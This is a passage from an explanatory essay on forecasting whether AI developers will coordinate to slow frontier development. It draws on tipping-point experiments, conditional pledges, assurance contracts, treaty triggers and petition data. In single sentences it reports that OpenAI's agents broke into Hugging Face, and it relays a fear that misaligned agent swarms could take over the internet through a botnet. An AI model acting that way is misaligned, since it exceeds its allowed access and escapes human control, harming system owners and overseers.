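Two other conditions show that obvious indicators can mislead. When students were rewarded for leading the change, some moved early in all six groups, but only three groups tipped, so early movers alone did not predict which groups would change. Immediate feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because students quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue.

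### The figure of 25 percent

People who predict social change often cite a different experiment, in which about a quarter of a group was enough to convert the rest. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

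The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. Each of five trials compared a group with less than 25 percent confederates to a group with 25 percent or more. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with more, a majority adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one trial, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

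Centola and colleagues had used a simple model to predict a sharp break. In the model, people choose the name most likely to match, based on their recent encounters. If people remember about 12 encounters, the critical minority in a large population is 24.3 percent, and it is smaller if they remember fewer. They say 25 percent is not universal. Earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

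The 25 and 35 percent figures measure different things. The first is the share of people who can convert the rest by never giving up. The second describes the incentives and is the highest tipping threshold that a group is likely to reach without help. No experiment showed that a movement succeeds once 35 percent have joined.

Neither figure transfers to a handful of companies. A quarter of three developers is less than one developer, so a single committed company would already exceed that share. If Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run in November counted as commitment, it would have been enough to bring in OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company can also resume training whenever it likes, whereas the confederates never went back to the old name.

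The incentives also differ, because nobody in the naming game gained by being the only one to use a different name, while a developer might gain a great deal by being the only one still racing. The players were anonymous equals who met many times for small sums, whereas developers know each other, differ in size and make a few very large decisions. Groups of ten in the Andreoni experiment tipped more often than groups of 20, but the changes took a long time and average earnings were the lowest of any condition. That is some evidence that small groups behave differently, though a group of ten students is still very different from three companies.

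Efferson also suggests that a population split into two camps with opposed identities may have no tipping point, and that commitment in one camp can harden opposition in the other. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model in which the same intervention can set off a cascade, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome the new behavior is for them. The percentages might be a better guide to employees inside one company, who are more numerous and more alike, but even there nobody has measured the incentives.

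### Early-warning signals from ecology

Efferson illustrates the Andreoni model with a simulation in which thresholds fall steadily from the start. Behavior hardly changes for the first five periods, begins to change quickly in the sixth, and by the ninth everyone has switched. A forecaster would like to detect the falling thresholds during the first five periods. Ecologists have a similar problem with lakes and fisheries, which can look healthy until shortly before they collapse. They have tried to solve it by studying how a system recovers from small disturbances.

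A stable lake returns to its usual state after a storm or a hot week. As the lake approaches the point where that state disappears, the forces that pull it back weaken and each recovery takes longer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review two statistical signs of this slowdown. Each measurement becomes more like the one before it, and the measurements vary more, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

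The simplest model has one equation. If y(n) is the distance from the stable level at step n, then

y(n + 1) = φy(n) + e(n),

where e(n) is a new random disturbance and φ is the fraction of the old distance that remains. The variance of y is the variance of e divided by 1 − φ². When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of y roughly quadruples even though the disturbances are no larger. At φ = 1, the system no longer recovers.

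A threshold model can behave this way too, with φ equal to the slope of the curve F at the stable level. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, about 80 percent of a small disturbance disappears each period when the standard deviation of thresholds is 10. Less than 30 percent disappears at 12, and almost none at roughly 12.2, where participation jumps to nearly everyone. Participation at 12 is still only about 4 percent, so an observer could anticipate the jump from the slower recovery but not from the number of participants.

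Du Plessis and colleagues list four conditions for this to work on real data. The system must drift slowly towards the point where its stable state disappears, the drift must keep a consistent trend, the random disturbances must be small and simple, and the data must be good and frequent enough to measure recovery. A coalition to slow AI probably meets none of these conditions. An accident or an announcement can change expectations overnight and push them past the tipping point while the low stable state still exists. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that in ecology, too, shifts caused by sudden shocks may come without warning. Even when a signal is genuine, we can't tell from it when the shift will come, and similar signals can precede gradual changes.

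The data would be hard to collect. Signature totals almost never fall, so they cannot show a recovery. Someone would need to ask the same people the same question at short intervals. For example, a trusted third party could ask senior staff at the three companies every week whether they would support a 60-day wait if the other two companies adopted one. The forecaster would then see whether support took longer each time to return to its usual level after an accident or policy speech.

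Even that might take too long. By the usual large-sample formula for the error in φ, distinguishing a value of 0.5 in one period from 0.7 in a later one takes about 126 readings in each period. Collecting both sets with weekly surveys would take nearly five years, and Anthropic's conditional statement dates only from June 2026.

Attempts to apply the method to human societies have met similar limits. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, a study of ancient settlements in the US Southwest, draws on more than 2,500 dwellings but relatively few time periods, and notes that recovery rates are extremely difficult to measure in real systems. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review of models that combine people and ecosystems, reports that adding human behavior can mute the usual signals, but that in many of the models social data gave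 better warnings than environmental data. Andreoni and colleagues suggest testing such signals in laboratory groups like theirs, where researchers could check them against many known outcomes. Until someone does, rising volatility deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that an AI coalition is near its tipping point.

### Kuran's argument that such shifts are unpredictable

More data might not reveal hidden thresholds. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran argued that because people hide their preferences, some revolutions come as a surprise but seem inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that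 would take him when his French visa expired. Early in 1917, weeks before revolution began in Russia, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see it.

These people had good access to information and strong reasons to judge correctly, but they didn't know what others thought and were afraid to say. After a revolution, people no longer fear airing old grievances, so historians can find plenty of causes. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution took the world by surprise and also that it was the inevitable outcome of a long development. Kuran thinks historians overestimate what the actors could have known because they see trends in the past that only later events revealed.

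These three cases are limited evidence because Kuran chose them for being surprises, and he acknowledges that observers anticipate some large social changes. They also can't show how often experts expected a revolution that never came. But they do show that confident, well-informed people, including those working to bring about a shift, can be badly wrong just before it happens.

The best reply to Kuran is that the difficulty of prediction depends on how much people conceal, which varies. An Iranian who criticized the Shah risked arrest by the secret police, whereas an AI executive willing to slow down if rivals do the same often wants them to know. AI also has few enough decision-makers for a forecaster to study each one, which was impossible with millions of Iranians. Kuran's own theory allows for detection, since it describes revolutionary leaders as exceptionally good at sensing a government's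 weakness. A forecaster can also be useful without predicting the date, by giving probabilities that prove about right over many forecasts.

This reply is persuasive against the view that forecasting is hopeless, but it doesn't justify much confidence in forecasts. Some actors don't know their own thresholds. A board that has never seen its two main rivals stop may not know what it would do if they did, in which case a survey can't reveal it. As the poll experiment showed, the result can also depend on an event that nobody has yet decided to hold. Good evidence may justify a probability of 20 or 30 percent for a shift within a year, but 95 percent would need evidence that is rarely available before the shift begins.

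Hindsight will affect judgments of AI forecasts too. The employees' statement of July 2026 will look like an obvious sign that the three developers were close if they adopt a 60-day wait in 2027, and like public relations if they don't. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down, before they know the outcome, how probable each expected observation would be if the coalition were near its threshold and if it were not.

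## Read developers' conditional pledges

Most evidence about thresholds is indirect, but sometimes a company states its own threshold. In a conditional pledge, it says what it would do and what others would have to do first. Developers made many statements about slowing down in 2026, but only a few contained both an action and a condition. Newspapers often reported the statements together as growing support for a slowdown.

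### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, comes closest to stating a threshold. Anthropic expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" as long as its rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require systems that do not exist yet, which would let developers verify that others around the world had really slowed or stopped, and would keep a bad actor from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

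The word "expect" makes this a prediction about Anthropic's behavior, so the company could carry on without strictly breaking its word. Slowing down could mean anything from a slightly later training run to a near stop, and the rivals could be two companies or ten. Anthropic adds that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer would have to join.

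Anthropic also writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own statement specifies none of these. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company did not respond when the magazine asked how such a pause would work.

Verification may be the harder of the two conditions. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, as evidence that verification can work, but concedes that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms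 control". Read literally, the statement would not have obliged Anthropic to slow down in June even if every rival had stopped that week, because nobody could have verified that they had. A forecaster therefore needs to track progress on verification separately from the number of willing companies.

### The September essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on September 12. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. That view changed because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce such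 risks. Amodei now saw a larger benefit in slowing down, which, under the threshold model, should lower the number of rivals Anthropic needs.

The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
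3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, regardless of what its rivals decided. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls this the key step for verifying any later promise to slow down. The step helps rivals check on Anthropic, but Anthropic's own condition is that it can check on them. The step brings that condition closer only if other companies copy it.

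The second step depends on other companies and, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, on government support. Amodei does not say how many companies would have to agree, or what Anthropic would do if OpenAI agreed and Google DeepMind refused. The third step could be any of several agreements. According to ABC News, Amodei considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. China could therefore join the easiest agreement without bringing a slowdown any closer.

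The essay also changes the action from the June statement, which mentioned a temporary pause. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. Although the November essay rejects a pause, Amodei wrote in it that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is also a conditional pledge, but the condition is a belief inside the company, which rivals cannot bring about and outsiders cannot check.

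### What other developers have promised

The day before Anthropic's June statement, OpenAI said in a report that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. It wanted democratic governments to determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. By late July, Axios reported, Altman was saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

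In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That statement is more informative than the general agreement, because a company looking for an excuse not to act would have kept those conditions. But addressing safety is much broader than slowing down, and Altman didn't name a slowdown that OpenAI would accept if its rivals did. Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) that Altman had told employees the company was considering a slowdown.

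OpenAI's statement of November 30 sounds stronger, but it doesn't specify how many rivals must hold back before OpenAI does. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them calling this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". The commitment would still allow OpenAI to build superintelligence if humans kept control.

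An older OpenAI promise does have a trigger. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge both the odds and the rival's values. The promise may also no longer apply. Brockman declared after the release of GPT-6 Astra that the AGI era had begun, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). If OpenAI believes it has already built AGI, no other project can build it first. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, disputes that Astra meets even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

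Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly offered approval. Demis Hassabis, its chairman, wrote that the direction of Amodei's essay was correct but the details needed refining, as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. Legg called the proposal worth considering and wanted more discussion of how to carry it out. In these remarks, neither leader said what Google DeepMind would do.

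Activists have sought firmer pledges. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get Hassabis, then chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies did. Hassabis did not do so during the strike. In January 2026, however, an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and every country paused, and he replied, "I think so." In March, marchers in San Francisco took the demand for a conditional pledge to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

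The Davos answer sets nearly the highest possible threshold, since a single country's refusal would release Google DeepMind from its pledge. It is also only a promise to advocate. Even so, it rules out a leader who would want to keep racing after everyone else had stopped, which would have left the company with no threshold.

Musk responded to the September essay with "Dario is right", without naming an action or a condition. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the same month xAI was incorporated. Another statement of agreement from him should barely change anyone's estimate of what the company will do.

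| Statement | What the developer would do | What others must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Slow down or temporarily pause | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators | Nothing |
| OpenAI, charter of 2018 | Stop competing and assist a rival | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators | Nothing further |
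| OpenAI, November 2026 | Never build superintelligence that people cannot control | Nothing |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Advocate a pause | Every other company and country pauses |
| Musk, September 2026 | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

No company in the table has promised to adopt a 60-day wait if the others do, which is the pledge most relevant to the model question. None of the statements comes from a Chinese developer, although Anthropic's and Hassabis's conditions both seem to require Chinese participation.

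### Conditions for relaxing safeguards

Companies also have thresholds for weakening their safeguards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. That commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

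In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under its new policy, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The June statement came less than four months later. Compared with the 2023 policy, it was a retreat from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one. On paper, Anthropic's threshold had risen from needing no rivals to join it to needing nearly all of them. A forecaster who starts the record in June, knowing only that AI companies had always refused to discuss a pause, will mistake the statement for a large step towards slowing down.

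Other companies have similar clauses. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

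These clauses are probably more sincere than promises to slow down, because a company gains little public credit by announcing when it might become less careful. They also suggest that one careless rival could be enough for a company to relax its safeguards, while nearly all its rivals may have to slow before it does. A coalition of such companies would therefore take a long time to form and could fall apart within a week. For example, if three developers would each drop an expensive precaution as soon as one other had, a single lapse would remove it from all three.

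### Four developers with compatible pledges

Suppose four developers have each made a sincere pledge. A will slow down if one other developer does, B if two others do, and C if all three others do. D will slow down if all three others do and the government also grants protection from antitrust law.

If each developer waits for the others to slow down first, none will. Developer A is the most willing, but even A won't slow down alone. Legal cover alone changes nothing, because D still sees three rivals racing.

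Binding pledges that take effect together produce a different result. You can find it by assuming that all four developers slow, then removing those whose conditions fail until no more drop out. With legal cover, each has three companions, so nobody drops out. Without it, D drops out at once. C then has only two companions and drops out, followed by B, which has only one, and A, which has none.

| Situation | Who slows if each waits for the others | Who slows if binding pledges take effect together |
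|---|---|---|
| No legal cover | Nobody | Nobody |
| Legal cover | Nobody | All four |
| Legal cover, and A slows unconditionally | A | All four |
| Legal cover, but nobody can verify what D does | Nobody | Nobody |
| No legal cover, but C needs only two others | Nobody | A, B and C |

When nobody can verify what D does, C cannot count D as a companion, and the coalition then unravels as it does without legal cover. In the last row, C asks for one fewer companion, and three developers slow without government help.

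The number of pledges is a poor guide to how near a coalition is to its threshold. Suppose ten more developers each promise to slow if all the rest do. That makes 14 pledges, but D still refuses without legal cover, so the newcomers' conditions fail and nobody slows. Verification and a way for developers to commit at the same moment matter much more than another pledge. A forecaster can write down each developer's condition, run the same elimination, and look for the developer whose refusal makes the others leave.

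D's condition may be a real obstacle or an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Felstead considers the legal risk real. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe triple damages, class actions could follow, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would therefore give D only part of the legal protection it wants, while a law requiring the slowdown would give it nearly all. One way to test D's sincerity is to see whether it takes steps that need no legal protection. If it cites the law but refuses even easy steps it could take alone, it probably has other reasons for holding back.

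### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is one way to reach the table's right-hand column. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its funding goal. No signer can end up acting alone, so an actor can safely reveal that it is willing to act.

The number of signatures needed to activate the contract affects who will sign. If the contract needs all five of the equal developers in Schelling's problem, each signer gains 5 units from the lower risk and gives up 3, while a developer that refuses gets nothing because the deal collapses, so everyone has a reason to sign. If four signatures are enough, the developer left outside does better than the signers. All five would like to be in its place, and they may wait for each other until the offer expires. Requiring all five removes the temptation to free-ride, but it gives every developer a veto, including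 one that would never sign.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variation in which the organizer pays the signers if too few others sign, so signers gain even when the contract fails. A foundation could offer AI companies such a payment, but it would have to outweigh whatever they feared from signing, including a lawsuit.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version closer to the industry's needs, which Felstead describes. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, the other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The developers could promise this to each other, or each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks using a shared auditor is easier to defend in court, but one company's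 failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

Developers don't have to wait for a government to design such a contract. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote on signing "Pacing the Frontier" that labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily. On September 29, six AI companies joined President Trump in a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord meant that no company had to go first, but it covered only actions that slow nobody down. It is therefore weak evidence about a slowdown, though it suggests that a president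 who wanted one could bring the necessary people together.

### Treaties with a published trigger

Governments have long used the same mechanism. The Paris Agreement on climate change was to take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. China and the United States, which together accounted for about 38 percent of emissions, joined in early September 2016. By September 21, 60 parties had joined, but they accounted for only about 48 percent of emissions. The agreement met the emissions requirement on October 5, after the European Union joined, and took effect on November 4.

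This is close to ideal for a forecaster, because anybody could look up how far the agreement was from its trigger and which countries could close the gap. The count of parties alone would have been misleading, since it passed 55 two weeks before the share of emissions met its threshold. An agreement among AI developers could likewise require both a number of companies and a share of the computing power used for frontier training.

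The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, shows how a trigger can make one party pivotal. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialized countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with 36 percent, refused in 2001. Russia had 17 percent, and without both countries the rest could reach only 47, so Russia could decide the treaty's fate by itself. It ratified in late 2004, after winning European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. A treaty that requires ratification by every country on a list can be even easier to block. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires it from 44 specified countries, and almost three decades later it had still not come into force.

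A trigger does not make a commitment demanding, either. Countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement and face no penalty for missing them, which is one reason so many joined so quickly. The more an AI agreement would slow development, the less likely it is to gain members as quickly as Paris did.

The trigger also has to be something outsiders can measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported Pachocki's proposal of perplexity as a shared metric. Whatever its faults as a limit, a published number is easier to check than a phrase like "at or near the frontier". For the 60-day wait, a pledge with all the parts that Anthropic says a credible pause needs could be as short as this:

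> We will not use a new frontier model to improve later models for 60 days after its training ends. This rule takes effect when the auditor named below confirms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed it. It ends after two years, or earlier if the auditor finds that one of us has broken it.

### The value of a pledge that costs nothing

Critics of the June statement thought its condition would never be met. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "Zero chance there will be a slowdown", and added that Musk would never slow down. He also doubted that Anthropic was sincere. If the critics are right about Musk, Anthropic could make any pledge that depends on him slowing down and never have to keep it.

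Anthropic also had reasons to make the promise whether or not it meant it. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had filed confidential papers for its share offering only the week before, and had recently become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Some observers suspected it of trying to stir up excitement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the September essay proposed slowing a race that its author's company was winning. None of this proves insincerity, but an insincere company in Anthropic's position might well have published the same words, which keeps the likelihood ratio low.

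Game theory gives a further reason to doubt these pledges. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may carry no information if the speaker benefits from the other side's cooperation whether or not the speaker plans to cooperate. A developer that intends to race would benefit if its rivals slowed, so it too has a motive to promise to slow if they do.

Rivals can learn from a conditional pledge what would be enough for a developer to stop. Before June, OpenAI could only guess whether Anthropic would ever stop. Afterwards, it knew that verification was the main thing to work on and could try to provide it. Employees and journalists can also quote the pledge if the condition is met and the company carries on.

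A small calculation shows when a pledge is enough to change a rival's decision. Suppose B gains 2 units if A and B both slow, loses 3 if it slows and A breaks its word, and gets nothing if it carries on. B should slow only if it thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to keep its word. If B starts at 30 percent and A's pledge has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, B moves only to 34 percent. The pledge would need a ratio above 3.5 to persuade B. But if verification lets B detect cheating early and resume, so that it loses only 1 unit, B needs just over 33 percent, and the same pledge is enough.

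So the critics are right about pledges without verification, and the reply to them becomes stronger as verification improves. This is why Anthropic's work on its own condition is more informative than the June sentence. Its evaluators have started work, and on November 30 it adopted a 14-day wait and delayed a training run. It is less clear how much Anthropic sacrificed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that investors saw the measures as a serious loss.

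For the model question, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for the June statement alone, and barely more than 1 for the approving remarks by Hassabis and Musk. These are judgments, and someone who trusts Anthropic more could defend 2 for the statement. A signed contract like the one above would justify a much higher ratio, perhaps 10, even before it took effect, because a company that planned to keep racing would run a real risk of having to stop if it signed.

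A rival can also test a pledge. If OpenAI published an offer to adopt a 60-day wait as soon as Anthropic did, with the same auditor inside both companies, Anthropic would have to accept, explain what was still missing, or stay silent. If Anthropic accepted, the coalition would include two of the three companies. If it added a condition it had never mentioned, that would suggest its real threshold was higher than the one it stated in June.

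## Read signatory counts on open letters

Most people who sign an open letter about AI don't control a training run. They give a name and perhaps a job title, and newspapers report the total as a sign of momentum. If the names are genuine, at least that many people were willing to be associated with the text. The total doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined to sign, what the signers would give up, or whether anyone who makes decisions for a frontier developer has changed their mind.

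### Four public letters

| Letter | Demand | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 (August 2026) |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | 134,015 (August 2026) |
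| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Hidden |

The pause letter made the most immediate demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all AI labs to pause publicly and verifiably, and for governments to impose a pause if the labs didn't act quickly. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signers, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), the institute's own retrospective, puts the total after one year at more than 30,000. The letter has gained fewer than 2,000 names since. It started a worldwide debate, but no developer paused.

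The extinction statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It was kept short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China acknowledged at a summit in England that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the companies led by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei kept training stronger models.

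The superintelligence statement drew new kinds of signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) names Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, alongside the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Eleven months after its launch, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls but wanted practical solutions. The calls fell short of a prohibition, and they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Amodei had called for pacing, so nobody can tell how much the statement contributed to them.

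*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand for a prohibition, alongside principles on monopolies, children, privacy and criminal penalties for executives. Dawn reported that its backers included Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers and the progressive group Public Citizen. The closest it has come to a result is the same speeches at the United Nations, which are just as hard to attribute to it.

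### What each text would cost

The superintelligence statement drew more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, but this doesn't mean support for slowing AI grew as much, because the two made different demands. In 2023, a lab that obeyed the pause letter would have had to stop work on its next large model that week. The superintelligence statement restricts systems that nobody had built when it appeared, so a company could endorse it without changing its immediate plans. The Daily Beast quoted one signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

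The extinction statement commits signers to even less, since it doesn't call for any particular action. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it two months after declining to sign the pause letter. Yet its count is by far the smallest in the table. Recruitment methods can easily affect a count more than the level of support does, and the statement's organizers sought out experts and executives, while the Future of Life Institute posted a web form open to everyone.

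Two older texts from one organizer make a fairer comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives 34,378 names for a letter against autonomous weapons and 5,218 for a later pledge on the same subject. The letter mainly asked governments to act, while the pledge committed its signers not to take part in developing such weapons. Publicity also differed, so the stronger commitment doesn't explain the whole gap, but one would expect it to reduce the number of signatures.

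A weak text draws more names partly because people can sign it for incompatible reasons. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, from November 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build dangerous AI while marketing itself as safety-focused. Its signers include Nate Soares, whose institute wants AI development halted, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns as Beff Jezos to speed it up. No slowdown would satisfy them both. Even signers of a detailed text may have reservations about parts of it. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration but noted that some of its liability provisions needed elaboration.

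A widely signed letter can give a forecaster no information about whether companies are close to slowing down. Suppose 900 of 1,000 senior AI staff would sign a sentence about extinction whether or not their companies were close. Suppose 200 would sign a demand for a 60-day wait at their own company if it were close, and 20 if it were not. The 900 signatures on the first letter wouldn't change the forecast, but the forecaster could learn a great deal from whether the second got 200 or 20.

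### What early growth predicts

The best data on signatures come from petitions to the British government, because researchers could record the failures as well as the successes. *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked 8,326 petitions every day for two years. A petition needed 500 signatures to get an official reply, and 94 percent fell short. Of the 534 that reached 500, 230 did so on the day they were launched, half took two days or less, and only 31 took more than 30 days.

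A slow petition's prospects fade quickly. At launch, the average petition had about a 6 percent chance of reaching 500 signatures. If it had not reached 500 by the end of the first day, its chance was just under 4 percent, and if it still had not after 30 days, about 0.4 percent.

Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, then followed 19,789 petitions on a newer site, hour by hour. Half got a single signature, and one in a thousand reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate. Those that got there within three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. The researchers describe the growth with the equation

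N(t + 1) = N(t)(1 + μr(t)),

where N is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is the petition's own appeal, and r is how well the site as a whole is still spreading petitions of that age. The value of r falls to 0.1 percent within ten hours, and after a day a petition's fate is "virtually set".

Successful petitions grew fastest at the start, and even the hourly data showed no slow build-up, whereas Granovetter's model would suggest a slow start for a crowd with varied thresholds. Yasseri and colleagues think this is because signing is so easy. Many people are already willing, and the organizer's main problem is to reach them while the petition is new. Early growth is therefore good evidence of how large the final count will be, but it mostly measures attention and is little help in judging whether anyone with a high threshold is close to acting.

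The website's design also affects which petitions people sign. In 2012 the British site began showing its six fastest-growing petitions on the home page. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014) found no significant change in the total number of signatures per day, but the most popular petitions gained at the expense of the others. An AI letter could likewise grow by drawing signers away from another AI letter, even if no more people care about the issue.

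None of this research shows that a large count changes policy, because it defined success as getting a reply or a debate. A petition against road pricing collected 1.8 million signatures in 2007, and officials admitted privately that it had helped to stop the policy. The largest petition in *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) had 4.15 million signatures and asked for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, but Britain never held one.

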